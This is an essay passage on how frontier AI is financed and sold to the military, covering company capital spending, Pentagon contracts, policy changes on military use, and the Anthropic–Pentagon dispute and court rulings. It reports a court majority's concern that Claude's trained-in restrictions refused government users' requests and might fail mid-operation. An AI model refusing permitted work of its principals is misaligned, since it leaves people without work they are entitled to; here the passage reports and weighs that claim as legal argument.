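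The government also supported nuclear power financially in its early years. The first full-scale American nuclear power station opened in 1957 at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. The Atomic Energy Commission paid for most of the reactor, and the local power company supplied the site and the turbine. The same year, Congress limited the industry's liability for an accident to $560 million, of which the government would pay $500 million. Until 1964 the government owned all the enriched uranium and leased it to power companies, and the plants that enriched it had been part of the weapons programme. Private utilities financed most of the later reactors, but the weapons programme never depended on their money.

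CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear technology, where the government developed the weapon and companies entered the field about a decade later. In AI, companies have led from the start, while everyone, including them, is still finding out what the technology can do and how it can go wrong.

### Private money for AI

Four American companies do most of the building. The figures below show their capital spending, mainly on data centres and the equipment inside them. They come from company results reported in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) and, for Microsoft's third quarter, in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

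| Company | July to September 2026 | Company forecast for 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210.2 billion | $720–740 billion |

The total for 2026 equals a little over 2% of American output, although some of the money is spent abroad. It is more than three times what the United States spent on nuclear weapons, including missiles and bombers, in an average year between 1940 and 1996.

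Not all of this spending is for AI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's third-quarter spending, and Amazon also builds warehouses. Google told investors that the vast majority of its spending went to technical infrastructure to support AI. Even if only two-thirds of the total were for AI, the companies would be spending about $490 billion on it in one year.

Until recently the four companies could pay for this out of profits from advertising, shopping and cloud computing, but that is getting harder. Fitzgerald calculates that their combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that capital spending at Google's parent company was 121% of the cash its operations brought in during the third quarter,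 and that the company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. So the people paying for frontier AI now include shareholders and lenders who may never use it.

The laboratories earn much less than their suppliers spend. OpenAI put its annualised revenue (recent monthly revenue multiplied by twelve) at more than $20 billion for the end of 2025, and Anthropic reported $14 billion in February 2026. Both figures have probably risen a good deal since. The laboratories make up the difference with money from investors, some of whom are also their suppliers. Amazon's second-quarter results, *Net sales increased 20% year-over-year* (2026), include $53.4 billion of pre-tax income that came mainly from the rising value of its stake in Anthropic, which buys computing power from Amazon.

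The Pentagon contributes little of this money. Its July 2025 agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had a ceiling of $200 million each, or $800 million in all. The four companies in the table are spending about $2 billion a day, so they spend that much in less than ten hours.

That comparison is a little unfair, because only Google is in both groups and because it compares a customer's payments with a supplier's investment. The $200 million ceiling is about a thousandth of Google's capital spending for 2026. It is about 1% of OpenAI's annualised revenue and 1.4% of Anthropic's. The Pentagon also buys AI indirectly. Its 2022 cloud contract with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle has a ceiling of $9 billion, but that is spread over several years and four companies.

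### One customer among many

Developing a model costs about the same whether one customer uses it or a million do. Suppose a new model costs $5 billion to develop. A defence ministry that commissioned it for its own use would pay the full amount. If the ministry instead bought the model from a company that earned 99% of its revenue from other customers, it would pay about $50 million of the development cost. A company that sold only to defence ministries would need 25 contracts of $200 million to recover the cost, and by then a competitor with civilian customers would probably have released something better.

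On the talk show TBPN in March 2026, Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter *Stratechery*, was asked why the American government did not have someone build it a model of its own. He said that government contracts are worth single-digit billions of dollars, while capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, which is viable only "if you're selling to everyone". The government is therefore one of many customers.

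Thompson's figures combine two different costs. He puts the models at hundreds of millions of dollars, and a country that spends around $1 trillion a year on defence could afford that, or ten times that. It could not easily pay for everything needed to make the next model, including chip factories, data centres and a new generation of models every few months. However, much of that capacity exists to serve customers, and a government would not need to copy it all. So it seems that a separate military frontier model would be poor value rather than unaffordable. A government at war, or one whose suppliers had all refused to sell, might pay for it anyway.

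Some AI companies depend less than others on selling to a wide range of customers. CNAS distinguishes four markets for AI: businesses, consumers, governments, and a company's own internal use, which earns money indirectly. Meta recovers much of its spending through internal use, by improving how it targets advertising. CNAS warns that internal use is the hardest market for governments to observe. A company that kept its best model for itself would have no military customers for it, but would still be developing something an army might want.

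If a legislature cut all military spending on frontier models, the companies would lose about 1% of their revenue and go on training the same models. Opponents of military AI who want to prevent any general model with military uses from existing would have to stop the commercial product.

But the state still pays to turn the model into a military system. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on its contract with Palantir for Maven to about $1.3 billion, more than the four model agreements combined. No bank or hospital shares the cost of connecting a language model to targeting data, so a legislature could probably end this work by refusing to fund it. Nuclear budgets were similar in that the warheads cost far less than the forces built around them, but the same government paid for both.

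### The precedent of Fairchild and Intel

Thompson compared AI companies with the early chip industry. In his telling, Robert Noyce, who helped found Fairchild Semiconductor in 1957 and Intel in 1968, decided that Intel would sell to the government but not design chips for it. Government work came with guaranteed orders, but the government would take the intellectual property and, more importantly, would never buy many chips. Designing and making chips required heavy upfront investment, so Noyce wanted the largest market available. RDCO's *Technological Scale and Government Control, Paramount/Netflix/Warner Bros* (2026), a summary of Thompson's newsletter, extends the point to Fairchild and adds that the American military modernisation of the 1980s relied on technology developed for civilians.

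Fairchild's first big orders were for transistors for a bomber's computer and then for the guidance system of the Minuteman nuclear missile. The economist John Tilton's 1971 study of the industry found that the American government bought essentially all the integrated circuits produced in the country in 1962, when they cost about $50 each. By 1968 the average price was a little over $2 and the government's share was 37%. Its purchases had grown enormously, but civilian purchases had grown faster. Noyce could turn down military design work partly because military customers had already paid for the expensive first years.

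Frontier AI companies did not have a stage like that. Governments funded much of the university research behind neural networks, but ChatGPT had a hundred million users before any frontier laboratory had a large defence contract. The chip precedent therefore supports Thompson's account of where an industry with high fixed costs ends up, but is a weaker parallel for how AI began.

The US government is no longer the chip industry's main customer, but it still has some control over the industry. The Pentagon now accounts for roughly 1 or 2% of the world's chip purchases and cannot tell the industry what to design. Yet since October 2022 the United States has used export law to restrict which AI chips Nvidia may sell to China, a market worth far more to Nvidia than the Pentagon is. In August 2025 the government also became a major shareholder in Intel, whose founder had kept the government at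 arm's length. It took a stake of about 10%, paid for partly with money from an award for making secure chips for the armed forces.

### What states still supply

American AI companies depend on government for more than contracts. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to subsidise chip factories and created a tax credit. Many American states exempt data centres from sales tax, which cost Virginia $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four federal sites for AI data centres and new power plants. Three of them, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River, had produced material for nuclear weapons.

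Other governments have invested directly. MGX, an investment company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, has bought shares in OpenAI and xAI. Frontier AI companies are privately run, but some of their capital comes from states.

None of these sums is large next to $730 billion a year. The companies depend more on the state's permission than on its money. A data centre needs a connection to the electricity grid, which regulators can delay, and the government can require chip designers to get a licence before they export. CNAS recommends attaching basic safety and security conditions to infrastructure approvals. It also suggests requiring companies to tell the government about certain severe risks, clarifying who is liable for accidents, and using government purchases to reward secure products.

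Governments can also compel companies to cooperate. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets an American president require companies to put government orders first. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the same law to make developers report any training run above a threshold of computing power, along with the results of their safety tests, even if the government had not paid for the model. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

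### More state money in China

If private funding were the main reason that civilian and military AI overlap, they should overlap less where the state pays more. China offers a rough check. In June 2025 Bank of America estimated that Chinese capital spending on AI that year would be 600 to 700 billion yuan ($84 to 98 billion), with about 400 billion yuan coming from the government. China also set up a state fund for chips in 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). In the United States, companies pay for nearly all capital spending on AI.

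The Chinese state's money has gone mostly into chips, data centres and the power supply. Private companies still develop most of the leading models. Alibaba paid for Qwen out of its own business, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Yet the procurement documents discussed earlier show parts of the Chinese armed forces asking for these models. As far as outsiders can tell, more public money has not produced a separate military line of frontier models, probably because a general model is cheap to reuse whoever paid for it, and cheaper still when the company publishes the weights.

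The Chinese case also shows that a company's funding may be a poor guide to its independence. Chinese law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, and the authorities have many informal ways to influence entrepreneurs. The Chinese government can probably direct a privately funded laboratory in Hangzhou more easily than the US government can direct one in San Francisco.

### Control without the budget

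Private funding takes some powers away from the state. The officials who ran the Manhattan Project chose its goals, knew what it had achieved and decided who could work on it. An American official today may learn what a new model can do only when the company discloses it. The government's remaining tools are better suited to slowing or blocking AI than to steering it.

A government saves money by cancelling a bomb programme, but halting frontier AI would destroy a great deal of private wealth and break many contracts. Google alone had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026. Chittum reports that about $500 billion of market value disappeared in a day after its parent company's third-quarter earnings were only slightly weak. CNAS worries that a single dominant provider could become too big to fail, which would erode the government's power over it. With many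 providers, however, it is harder to control who gets access to powerful models.

So the state keeps most of its power to intervene, but the economic cost of using it is much higher and rises with every data centre. That weakens control in practice even where the law has not changed. It also makes the state much less likely to renounce AI as a whole than to renounce particular military systems, which it funds itself and can save money by cancelling.

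Investors could also stop the spending without a government decision. The Manhattan Project did not have to make a profit, but companies with negative free cash flow have to keep persuading lenders that customers will come. If lenders lost confidence, progress would also slow for armed forces that rely on commercial models.

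## Why did AI companies turn to defence customers?

Defence contracts bring frontier AI companies only about 1% of their revenue. Even so, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all loosened their rules on military work between January 2024 and February 2025, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The companies mostly cite competition with China as the reason for the change. They probably also hoped for larger contracts and goodwill in Washington, and selling an existing model to one more customer cost little.

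### Google and Project Maven

In September 2017 Google signed a contract to help Project Maven identify objects in drone footage. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that in April 2018 thousands of employees petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and that dozens resigned the following month. In June Google's cloud division announced that it would honour the contract but would not seek another for Maven.

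The same day Google published a set of AI principles, with a list of four kinds of technology that it would not design or deploy:

- technology likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, and anything else whose main purpose or use was to injure people or directly help to injure them
- surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms
- technology whose purpose went against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

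Google kept its other military business, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue. The NZ Herald reported that its cloud division still wanted a share of the billions the Pentagon was spending on cloud services. Google also said it would not have bid for Maven if the principles had existed earlier. It apparently read the pledge broadly at the time, since its software labelled objects in video and did not fire weapons.

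### What changed and what stayed prohibited

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported that a rewrite had removed "military and warfare". The new policy still prohibited users from harming others or using the service to "develop or use weapons". OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Verdict that it was already working with DARPA, a Pentagon research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and that it had been unclear whether the old wording allowed this.

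Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who has studied AI since the 1970s, told The Intercept that the new wording allowed OpenAI to support military operations as long as it did not work on weapons, narrowly defined. She called that distinction disingenuous, because a weapon is part of a larger system that includes command and control.

The Pentagon had already tried the models despite the old ban. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*, citing *Wired*, reports that defence officials were experimenting with them in 2023 through Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's software.

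Anthropic kept its general rules and made exceptions for governments. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from that June, prohibited designing weapons and tracking people without their consent, including through "battlefield management applications". But Anthropic could set different restrictions in government contracts, and it did so to let selected agencies analyse foreign intelligence, for example to get early warning of military activity. The bans on disinformation campaigns, censorship, malicious cyber operations and the design or use of weapons still applied to those agencies. When Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced their partnership in November 2024, they did not mention any change to these rules. The partnership let defence agencies use Claude on a network cleared for secret data.

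Meta's terms for Llama, its free downloadable models, prohibited military, warfare, nuclear and espionage uses, according to Mobile World Live. In November 2024 Meta exempted American government agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) gave examples of uses ranging from sorting aircraft maintenance documents to planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities. In September 2025 Meta extended the exemption to some allied governments (*Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, 2025). The prohibition had done little to stop researchers in China's armed forces, who had already built an intelligence tool on an early Llama model.

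In December 2024 OpenAI and Anduril agreed to work on defences against drones. Anduril (2024) said the companies would train models on its data about drone threats to help operators detect, assess and respond to attacks. OpenAI did not change its published ban on developing or using weapons, so it evidently did not think the ban covered drone defence.

Google dropped its list of four exclusions on 4 February 2025. In *Responsible AI*, it promised instead that its work would stay consistent with international law and human rights, and that it would assess whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks. Those commitments resemble two of the old exclusions, but the specific bans on weapons and surveillance were gone.

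Google said, as part of its explanation, that AI had become a general-purpose technology, as pervasive as mobile phones and the internet. That is a good reason to expect military customers, but a weaker one for dropping the pledge, which had ruled out particular uses and never stopped Google from selling general tools to the armed forces.

The rules now depend heavily on the customer. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid the development, purchase or use of weapons, as well as national security uses that OpenAI has not approved, but allow case-by-case exceptions for particular partners. The same request to the same model may therefore be forbidden for one customer and allowed for another, much as identical cylinders of American uranium can have different permitted uses.

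### Inside the July 2025 agreements

The Pentagon announced the four agreements on 14 July 2025. Its chief AI officer at the time, Doug Matty, said it would use "commercially available solutions" for warfighting, intelligence and office systems (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). In September 2026, The Intercept published more details from over 400 pages of contract documents, which it had obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

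The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". They also agreed to advise officials. Each would comment on the Pentagon's strategy for adopting AI and give briefings on how its models performed and where the technology was heading. Engineers and policy experts from all four would join tabletop exercises, in which participants play through a realistic scenario. The companies would forecast the risks of their next models, so that the Pentagon could avoid "strategic surprise". Google's agreement included seminars on responsible AI and briefings on how America's adversaries use AI.

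Later amendments added work that the government redacted from the released copies. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026, which covers classified networks, lets the company place engineers with military units, including the commands that run operations. It also has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. The Intercept found no such section in the documents from Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for those companies' agreements on classified networks, so the absence may mean little.

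Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, said that the companies' risk forecasts so far had offered little evidence, and that asking companies to report the risks of their own products was a conflict of interest. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, argued that the contracts cast doubt on the limits that companies say they have set on autonomous weapons, because all four had agreed to refine models for "autonomous systems". But that phrase could also describe a supply drone or a program that defends a computer network. OpenAI replied that its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions and directing autonomous weapons. Outsiders cannot easily check who is right because so much of the text is redacted.

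### What the companies stood to gain

Expected revenue is a more plausible motive than the revenue available so far, which is too small to explain much. Fortune (2024) described most of the armed forces' work with generative AI that November as small projects and tests, but thought the relationship could become huge. When OpenAI dropped its ban on military use, Palazzolo's *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* pointed out that the company could now enter a lucrative market. The Pentagon's budget is close to $1 trillion a year.

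Anthropic's choices are hard to explain by near-term revenue. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), said in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company gave up "several hundred million dollars" by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, which is more than the $200 million ceiling on its Pentagon agreement. He was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time and had reason to stress the company's patriotism, but the lost sales would still have cost the company money.

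All of the companies that changed their rules have cited international rivalry. OpenAI and Anduril described an "accelerating race" with China, Google said that democracies should lead in AI, and Amodei wrote of defeating "autocratic adversaries". Meta's version of the argument closely matched its commercial interests. Clegg, then its president of global affairs, expected the world to settle on one open standard for AI models, as it had with Linux and Android. He argued that the standard should be American, and Meta's own model, Llama, was the obvious candidate.

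Rivalry with China cannot explain the timing by itself. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, but Google left Maven the following year. By 2024 the United States had restricted chip exports to China, and the war in Ukraine had shown how much armies could do with cheap drones and commercial software, so companies could more easily justify defence work to staff and the public.

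The desire for government goodwill is harder to document, because a company is unlikely to give it as a reason. AI companies need grid connections, export licences and tolerable regulation, and the July agreements gave four of them a formal way to advise the Pentagon on AI strategy. Meta endorsed the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in the same announcement that opened Llama to allies. But a wish to please that administration cannot explain the earlier decisions, because OpenAI and Anthropic changed their policies while Joe Biden was president, and Meta announced its exemption just before the November 2024 election.

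The ease of adapting a general model fits the timing best. For Maven, Google had engineers working on a particular military task. By 2024 the companies' products could already summarise intelligence reports, although nobody had built them for that. When Palantir announced that Claude was coming to secret networks, it illustrated what the combination could do by citing an American insurer that had used 78 AI agents to cut part of its underwriting from two weeks to three hours. Palantir said it was now giving the government the same advantage. Meta had even less to do, since its model weights were already public and contractors could adapt them.

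Serving defence customers costs AI companies little, so a modest incentive, such as a $200 million contract, is enough to attract them. Some of the work is still specific to the military, such as posting engineers to commands and training models on Anduril's drone data.

### What employees objected to

In 2018, Google employees petitioned the company to promise never to build warfare technology. OpenAI employees made narrower demands after the Anduril announcement. On internal forums, they asked for more transparency and doubted that the technology's use could stay limited to countering drone attacks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism*. Their doubt was reasonable, because the announcement also listed "legacy manned platforms" among the aerial threats facing American forces. In it, Sam Altman said the partnership would protect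 American military personnel.

In early 2026, before OpenAI agreed to put its models on classified networks, 96 employees signed an open letter about the Pentagon's demands. They asked the company to keep refusing to allow its models to be used for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight, Gizmodo reports. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of the robotics team, resigned on "principle" after the agreement, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). One employee told CNN, in a report carried by KQ2, that many colleagues accepted the need to support the government in its competition with China but felt the company had rushed the deal.

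Altman agreed it was "definitely rushed". He also warned at a staff meeting that Elon Musk's xAI might tell the Pentagon "we'll do whatever you want", according to Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript*. The argument that a rival would do the work anyway has some force when models are easy to replace, as the Pentagon showed when it swapped Claude for other models in Maven. But every company can make this argument, and it could justify accepting almost any terms.

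The narrower demands suggest that opinion among AI researchers has changed, though the evidence is thin. Google and OpenAI are different companies, and people who oppose all military work may have left or never applied. It is hard to tell why people left, since most of those who left OpenAI in 2024 gave only stock explanations in public (Lazzaro, 2024).

General models also make this kind of protest harder. A Google engineer could refuse to work on Maven because it was a separate project with a known purpose. Someone who improves ChatGPT's reasoning improves both the version for students and the version for soldiers. That person can resign or sign a letter, but often has no military project to turn down.

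### What a reactor vendor would have to do

A company that sells power reactors could not enter weapons work by changing its usage policy. It would need an enrichment or reprocessing plant to make weapons material, secret design information, and staff cleared to use that information. In the United States, the government owns the warheads and the main plants that make them, so a company normally takes part by running one of those plants under contract. In a state that has renounced nuclear weapons, the work would also breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

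During the Cold War, General Electric sold power reactors and also ran the government's plutonium works at Hanford and a Florida plant that made neutron generators, which help start the chain reaction in a warhead. But its civilian and military products were different and were made at separate sites, and the reactors it sold to power companies did not supply the weapons programme.

Supplying power to a military base would be much easier for a reactor vendor, and the US Army plans to use small commercial reactors this way. Much of what soldiers do with ChatGPT is similar support work. But powering bases brings a reactor no closer to being a weapon, whereas a language model that reviews contracts on GenAI.mil can also help plan strikes in Maven once engineers have connected it to the data.

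## Can a company sell a general model and refuse some military uses?

From 2024, Anthropic supplied its Claude models to American defence and intelligence agencies on terms that excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and moved its work to competitors. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results on whether the Pentagon acted lawfully.

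### The two exclusions

The fullest public account of the dispute is the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for Pentagon work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, as well as some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. The terms had always included the two exclusions.

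Anthropic gave different reasons for refusing autonomous warfare and surveillance. It thought Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be very serious. On surveillance, it argued that existing law was not written to address what AI now lets a government learn about its citizens. It also feared that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended. Better models could remove the objection to autonomous weapons but would strengthen the legal objection to surveillance.

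Anthropic could not enforce either exclusion. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter a model or shut it down once it was running on a military system. Anthropic had to rely on the customer's promises without inspectors to check them, much as Canada had relied on India's promise to use a reactor only for peaceful purposes.

### From "all lawful uses" to a blacklist

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon said that Anthropic would first have to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Under that language, Congress, the courts and the executive branch set the limits on how a model is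 used, and a supplier may not add its own.

The Pentagon's practical worry was that Anthropic might interfere during an operation. Emil Michael, its head of research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its exclusions. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon before it acted that the company had no objection to that use. Still, no commander would want to phone a supplier for permission during an operation, even if only the two excluded uses required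 it.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later observed that threatening to use the Act implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, while threatening the designation implied that it was a danger to national security.

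Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the armed forces could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

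Hegseth's announcement threatened far more than Anthropic's defence revenue. The company estimated that the full set of restrictions could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, because so many of its customers and partners also work for the government. The Pentagon can therefore threaten the civilian sales of a company that sells one model to everyone, even though such a company depends little on the Pentagon's money.

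Government lawyers later described a narrower ban, telling the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The designation before that court would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a military system, as long as Claude itself was not part of the system. The Pentagon also had trouble deciding where military use of a general model begins.

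### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts.

| | California case | Washington case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | Section 3252, on buying sensitive defence systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might interfere | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| How, at its broadest | "Subvert" a system | "Manipulate" a product |
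| Decision | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by 2–1 |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

Lin found that the government's whole case rested on a four-page memorandum by Michael. The main fear was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. In court the government dropped that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, and Michael had attributed the loss of trust largely to the company's statements in the press. Lin therefore ruled that the government had retaliated against protected speech. She also ruled that it had denied Anthropic a hearing and gone beyond what Section 3252 allowed. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

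The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reviewed the designation under the 2018 law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. The restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked, and the dispute over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model could shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

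The majority did not think it mattered that Anthropic had no access to a model after delivery, because the company shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon could not be expected to rely on systems "trapped in amber". The majority also considered Anthropic's motives irrelevant, because the legal definition, in words that Bot Mutiny quotes, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

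The point about new versions is a good one, because Hegseth wants the newest models within 30 days of their release, which makes the armed forces depend on training decisions that a company has not yet made. But every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the same reasoning would apply to Anthropic's replacements. The evidence of past refusals is also weaker than it seems. In a 2025 incident that the government cited repeatedly in California, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, not the national security version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

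Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that "manipulate" in the 2018 law covers only deliberate subversion and deception, because it ends a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In her view, Congress had not meant it to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

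Henderson's reading fits the list of verbs better. The majority's best textual argument is that Congress wrote "any person" in this law but "an adversary" in the older one. Commentators are also divided. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, criticises the California decision for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer also filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case, while more than a dozen groups, including retired officers and employees of OpenAI and Google, supported Anthropic.

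On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law stands for now.

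### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

In early March the Pentagon gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Lin suspended the Section 3252 designation later that month, but her order did not require anyone to keep using Claude. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the danger of courts managing military procurement during a war.

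On 10 September, about a week after the 180 days ran out, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the move away from Anthropic on classified systems was complete and that the rest would be done by the end of the month. Vincent reports that he also called relying on a single model a mistake, whatever one thought of the dispute, because the leading model changes so often. The Pentagon now uses several. Michael did not say what the 90% measured, and he had an obvious interest in making the change look easy. Even so, the Pentagon evidently took about six months to replace a model it had used in wartime.

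Hegseth's January order implies that the new suppliers accepted "any lawful use". OpenAI reached its agreement on classified work on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. The limits it describes on surveillance and autonomous weapons sound close to Anthropic's, though Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". The contract wording that OpenAI published allows all lawful purposes, and it bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy, that limit could narrow, whereas Anthropic's exclusion would still have applied.

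OpenAI may have weaker written protections but more protection in practice, because it supervises its classified models with its own safety software. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for fear that it would interfere, yet accepted OpenAI, which had more technical ability to do so. This suggests the Pentagon cared more about who had the authority to set limits than about the technical risk.

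Less is known about the terms for Google and xAI, whose agreements on classified networks The Intercept had not obtained by September.

### Thompson, Patel and Smith on the nuclear comparison

Amodei had written that AI was comparable to nuclear weapons, and Ben Thompson of *Stratechery* took the comparison literally. In a passage that Gruber (2026) reproduced on 2 March, Thompson wrote that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the armed forces, the United States would have had good reason to destroy it. He thought that unless Anthropic left decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the president, the government would destroy the company or remove Amodei. He argued that no state could tolerate an independent centre of power on that scale.

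Thompson's argument is plausible as a prediction about states, since the American government has kept ownership of its nuclear weapons. But he conceded that current models do not rival the armed forces, so his argument applies to a power that Anthropic might have one day but did not have in 2026, when the Pentagon could turn to several competitors. The argument would be much stronger against a company with a long lead over all the others.

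Thompson also argued that elected officials, not an unelected chief executive, should decide how the country uses its military power. Officials should make the decisions to use force, but they still do when a company refuses to sell for a particular purpose, because they can buy elsewhere or ask Congress for a law. The policy writer Dean Ball agreed that the armed forces should probably not accept terms like Anthropic's, but thought the rational response was to cancel the contract.

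The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who joined a brief supporting Anthropic, replied that AI resembles industrialisation more than a bomb. His comparison describes the technology better, because a general model is useful in most of the economy. Steel, engines and chemicals decided wars, but governments did not conclude that they had to control every factory. They regulated particular products, such as explosives, and bought the others they needed.

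Patel's analogy between AI and industrialisation is weaker on who holds the power, because industrialisation spread across many thousands of firms, while only a handful of companies make frontier models. Industrial states also compelled factories to produce for them in wartime, and the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use, comes from that tradition. The analogy is a good reason not to treat an AI company as a private nuclear power, but it does not show that the company has a right to refuse its government.

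Noah Smith, an economics blogger, sided with Thompson in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, although he counts Amodei as a friend. He argued that a state needs a monopoly on the use of force, which is why Americans may own guns but not working tanks or nuclear bombs, and that no government will leave AI in private hands if it becomes as powerful as its makers expect. Smith also asked why anyone can already use AI agents without a licence, when an angry teenager might one day use them to obtain a deadly virus. He suspected the main reason was that nobody had yet used an agent in such an attack.

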